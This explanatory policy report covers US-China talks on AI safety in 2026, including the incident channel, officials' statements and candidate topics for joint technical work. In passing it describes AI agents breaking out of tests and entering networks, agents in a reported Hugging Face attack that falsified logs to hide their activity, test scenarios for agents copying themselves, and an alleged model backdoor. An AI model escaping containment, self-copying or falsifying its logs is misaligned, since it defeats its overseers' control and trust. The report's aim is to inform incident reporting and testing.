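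It accepted within a week, when Xi visited Washington. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares the two governments' written accounts of the result. The Chinese foreign ministry announced a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The White House described the same outcomes but used "super intelligence" instead of "AI", and said both leaders had agreed to the new term.

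Neither side has explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what the two governments would tell each other. One investor asked whether the channel would cover a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash. These would need different experts at each end, since a specialist in AI agents could do little about a market crash.

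The most obvious use of government talks is to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory break out of a test and enter the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from the United States, and their government might have only hours to decide whether the US government had ordered it. A quick message from the United States could help, but only if Chinese officials had some reason to believe it.

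The channel also depends on arrangements within each country. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks both governments first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side and find technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent accessing websites or other online resources without authorisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, an agent that entered a government database and only read a few files might never be reported.

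China has more experience with compulsory reporting. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, and suggests the United States could learn from them. The American guidance of October 2026 is voluntary, so the US government could fail to learn of an incident it had promised to report.

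In mid-November the channel was still not working. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. That may be enough for a slow-moving dispute, but AI agents can do a lot of damage before those officials speak.

### What officials said in November

Bessent came closest to offering joint technical work in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted human judgement to stay in control of the technology. These were prepared remarks to an American audience, so they show what one government hoped to do.

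Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. This was a clear change from Geneva, where the Chinese side had reportedly avoided the subject. But the account doesn't mention the incident channel or an exchange of test methods.

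The next day, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on military AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the meeting. Bessent's wording leaves the scope of the reported agreement unclear. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then speaks only of major military actions and operations. An AI system that chose a target for a single drone without human involvement would violate the broader version but perhaps not the narrower one.

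Trump's remarks are even harder to use as evidence. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he told Fox News he and Xi both wanted AI regulations, but VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that, after returning from China, he said the two countries could work together on safeguards but also that "whoever wins SI wins". September's written agreement is therefore a better guide to what the two governments accept than anything their officials said in November.

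### Britain's position

Britain has worked with China on AI safety mainly alongside other countries. Its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park produced a declaration in favour of international cooperation on AI risks. Britain's science and technology department then led the first International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, to which 30 countries contributed, including China and the United States. The report gave scientists from all three countries a common summary of the evidence but did not commit their institutes to joint experiments.

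In November 2026, Britain joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The signatories promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said that China opposed closed and exclusive groups in the field.

UK AISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory have similar enough test programmes to be natural partners. However, UK AISI's access to American models depends partly on Washington, so it might avoid any exchange with a Chinese laboratory if American officials could see it as a leak.

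### A Chinese proposal for common categories

Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua, a state university. Xiao suggests that the two governments organise their dialogue around three categories from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by nonstate actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. Neither government would have to adopt the other's terms, and experts from both countries contributed to the report's first edition.

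The three categories roughly match TC260's application, inherent and derivative risks. They match poorly on loss of control, which TC260 splits between inherent and derivative risks. In Xiao's scheme, both parts would presumably be malfunctions, so one group of specialists could more easily discuss them together.

The phrase "misuse by nonstate actors" leaves out attacks by governments, which are a large part of what the two sides fear from each other. This probably makes the category acceptable to both, because each can discuss terrorists and criminal gangs without admitting to any actions of its own.

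Xiao would start with cyberattacks and biological misuse, then have a joint technical working group discuss evaluation methods and incident reporting. Protecting children and helping workers whose jobs change might be the easiest subjects politically. Xiao suggests starting with designated contacts in the relevant agencies for emergencies. These are one scholar's proposals. Xiao acknowledges that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to shape much of the discussion.

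### What sharing research could give away

The dangers of joint research vary by topic. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a partner a chance to commit sabotage. They consider verification research and shared protocols easier for rivals to work on together than joint evaluations or shared infrastructure. They did not examine the benefits of each topic in detail, so the low-risk topics are not necessarily useful.

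RAND is more cautious about technical cooperation and recommends subjects such as incident reporting and risk management. It cites the Cold War precedent of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union because both countries benefited if neither launched by accident. But it refused to share the technology with Pakistan, partly because it feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness. Safer AI could have a similar effect, since an army is more likely to use an agent that reliably follows orders.

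### Five candidate topics

The table applies three questions to each topic. Britain and the United States appear separately where their positions differ.

| Topic | Is it in both sides' official texts? | Do both sides already work on it? | What could sharing reveal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agents for loss of control | Yes in China and Britain; partly in the United States | Yes in China and Britain; CAISI studies cheating in tests | Ways to make agents more capable or break out of a sandbox |
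| Shared definitions of incidents | Yes, but without an agreed definition | Each country has its own categories or guidance | Little from definitions; weaknesses from actual reports |
| Safeguards against biological misuse of open-weight models | All name the biological danger; China and Britain also address open-weight safeguards | Yes, at Chinese universities and UK AISI | Which knowledge specialists consider most dangerous |
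| Interpretability | Yes | Yes, though Concordia AI found relatively little Chinese work on advanced models | Ideas for more efficient models |
| Verifying claims about a model | All support some outside checks, mostly within their own countries | Research is at an early stage | Details of chips and data-centre security |

#### Shared definitions of incidents

The two governments have the strongest reason to start here, because their channel cannot work well without a definition. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in codifying knowledge that both sides already have, but they warn that countries and companies often use international standards to advance their own interests.

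China and the United States categorize AI incidents differently enough to cause confusion. If a chatbot sends banned political text to a million people, Chinese officials may treat it as a content security emergency, while American officials would not consider it an AI incident. A better starting point for a common definition is an agent that breaks into a hospital network without being told to. American agencies would call this a "control incident", and China's policy on agents also lists loss of control as a risk.

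Researchers could test a draft definition before a crisis by giving Chinese and American officials the same 30 descriptions of past incidents and asking which ones they would report. If the two groups disagreed on half of them, the definition would need more work. The test would cost little and would not require either side to disclose a new incident.

Reports of real incidents are more sensitive. A company that explains exactly how its agent escaped may help someone else repeat it. A first notification could leave out the method and give the time, the affected systems and whether the activity has stopped.

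#### Tests for loss of control

Chinese and British scientists already test for loss of control in similar ways, and Shanghai AI Laboratory runs some of its tests on UK AISI's Inspect software. Bucknall and colleagues see little risk in sharing such general software. They are more concerned about sharing elicitation techniques, which testers use to get the best performance out of a model. If a tester reveals which tools and instructions turned a failed cyberattack into a successful one, a rival can use them to improve its own cyberattacks.

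The institutes could reduce this risk by agreeing on scenarios and scoring rules but running the tests separately. In one of the Shanghai laboratory's scenarios, for example, an agent's operating resources shrink. Both sides could define what counts as the agent trying to copy itself, then run the scenario on an open-weight model that anyone can download. If they got different results, they would learn something about their methods without giving each other access to private models. They would still need to keep the exact wording of some tests secret, because a model trained on published tests might recognise them.

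Another option is to compare the systems that monitor and stop agents. Bucknall and colleagues think this would be less risky than joint tests of the models. It would also suit the American government, which already advises companies to monitor agents and stop them quickly.

#### Safeguards for open-weight models

Biological misuse of open-weight models affects both countries directly. Chinese companies release many of these models, Americans download them, and neither government can recall the copies. Both governments have an interest in preventing misuse whether or not they agree that AI will become superhuman, so this topic is easier to discuss than long-term loss of control.

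But the evidence that a safeguard works can be sensitive. A good test includes the steps in making a weapon that novices find hardest, and a list of those steps would help anyone planning to make one. Scientists could develop the method on a harmless substitute, for example by removing detailed knowledge of baker's yeast from a model and measuring how much retraining restores it. Each government could then test the same method on dangerous material in private. The results might differ, because knowledge of a dangerous virus may be more or less closely tied to the rest of biology than knowledge of yeast is.

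A successful method would also need to be adopted by developers of open-weight models, and no national rule in China or the United States requires them to use it. Companies might adopt it voluntarily if it were inexpensive and did little harm to a model's general usefulness.

#### Interpretability

Interpretability appears in all three countries' texts, but it is the hardest of the five topics to share between governments. RAND warns that discoveries about how models work have sometimes led to more efficient designs. Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips, could benefit more from such designs than their American rivals. RAND accepts that Chinese scientists would probably make many of the same discoveries themselves, but thinks that even a lead of a few months could matter.

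Access is also uneven, because American and British researchers can examine the internal workings of leading Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese researchers cannot do the same with closed American ones. A joint project on Chinese models could therefore expose more weaknesses on the Chinese side. Universities can keep publishing openly and working together on small models, where both concerns are weaker. Chinese and American academics have already collaborated in this way. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American papers had no foreign co-author.

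#### Verifying claims about a model

Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made. An evaluator might try to find out what data a company used to train a model, whereas a verifier would check the company's statement that it used a particular dataset. Bucknall and colleagues favour this topic because the check need not reveal anything beyond the claim itself, and because both sides would find it easier to trust a tool they had helped to build.

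Such a tool could be useful in the dispute over Moonshot AI. American companies accuse Moonshot of copying from their models, but Moonshot has denied that the improvements in Kimi K3 came from copying. If Moonshot could prove which data it used, software might search that data for copied answers without showing the rest to an inspector. These methods are not ready to settle a dispute over a large commercial model.

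Verification could also make the incident channel more credible. If Washington told Beijing that an intrusion by AI agents was an accident, the agents' activity logs could support the claim. But VOA reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Researchers would need records that an agent cannot change, and a way to show the relevant part without revealing how the model or the company's network works.

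Joint development also carries risks. Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its chips and security systems, and a dishonest partner could build a hidden flaw into the tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the software and paying outsiders to find flaws. Open development would make sabotage harder, but inspectors could still learn sensitive details on site.

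### Export controls, copying and mistrust

New American export controls took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They cover some data centres outside China that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that one source expected the controls to delay the next model from Zhipu (Z.ai) until at least early 2027. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

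The effect of the chip controls on safety is uncertain. Slower releases would give testers more time to examine each model, but a company short of computing power may cut safety experiments before it cuts training. The controls also make cooperation harder politically, because American officials want to discuss AI incidents without discussing chips, while Chinese officials regard the chip limits as part of the problem.

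The accusations of copying concern distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of doing this on an industrial scale while stripping out safety protections, according to the Los Angeles Times. The memo did not accuse the Chinese government of approving the practice. Anthropic said in September that it had stopped distillation attempts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot.

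These disputes affect joint testing. To show that a model deceived its operators, a tester may need to publish thousands of the model's answers and much of its written reasoning, which someone could also use to distill the model. OpenAI has said that it disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. American companies are therefore likely to prefer sharing scores over full records, although results are harder for others to check from scores alone.

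Each side also suspects that safety talks serve the other's interests. Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". American critics fear that China will use its weaker position to win concessions, as they believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Both fears make more sense for limits on development than for shared definitions or test methods, which need not slow either country down. But a test can later become the basis for a limit, so officials may still be wary of helping to design tests.

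Each side also distrusts the other's models. Xiao writes that a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. Yet during the Hugging Face incident, defenders used an open-weight model from Z.ai to help contain the American agents. They needed no agreement between governments because Z.ai had already published the model's parameters.

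Relations worsened again at the end of November, when the US government warned American companies about growing risks in China. Its advisory mentioned possible travel restrictions on foreign and Chinese workers and executives, and China's commerce ministry called it "malicious smearing", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi still planned to meet in Miami in December. Xiao recommends that scientists meet online or in third countries, since some researchers already worry that joining technical exchanges could make future travel harder.
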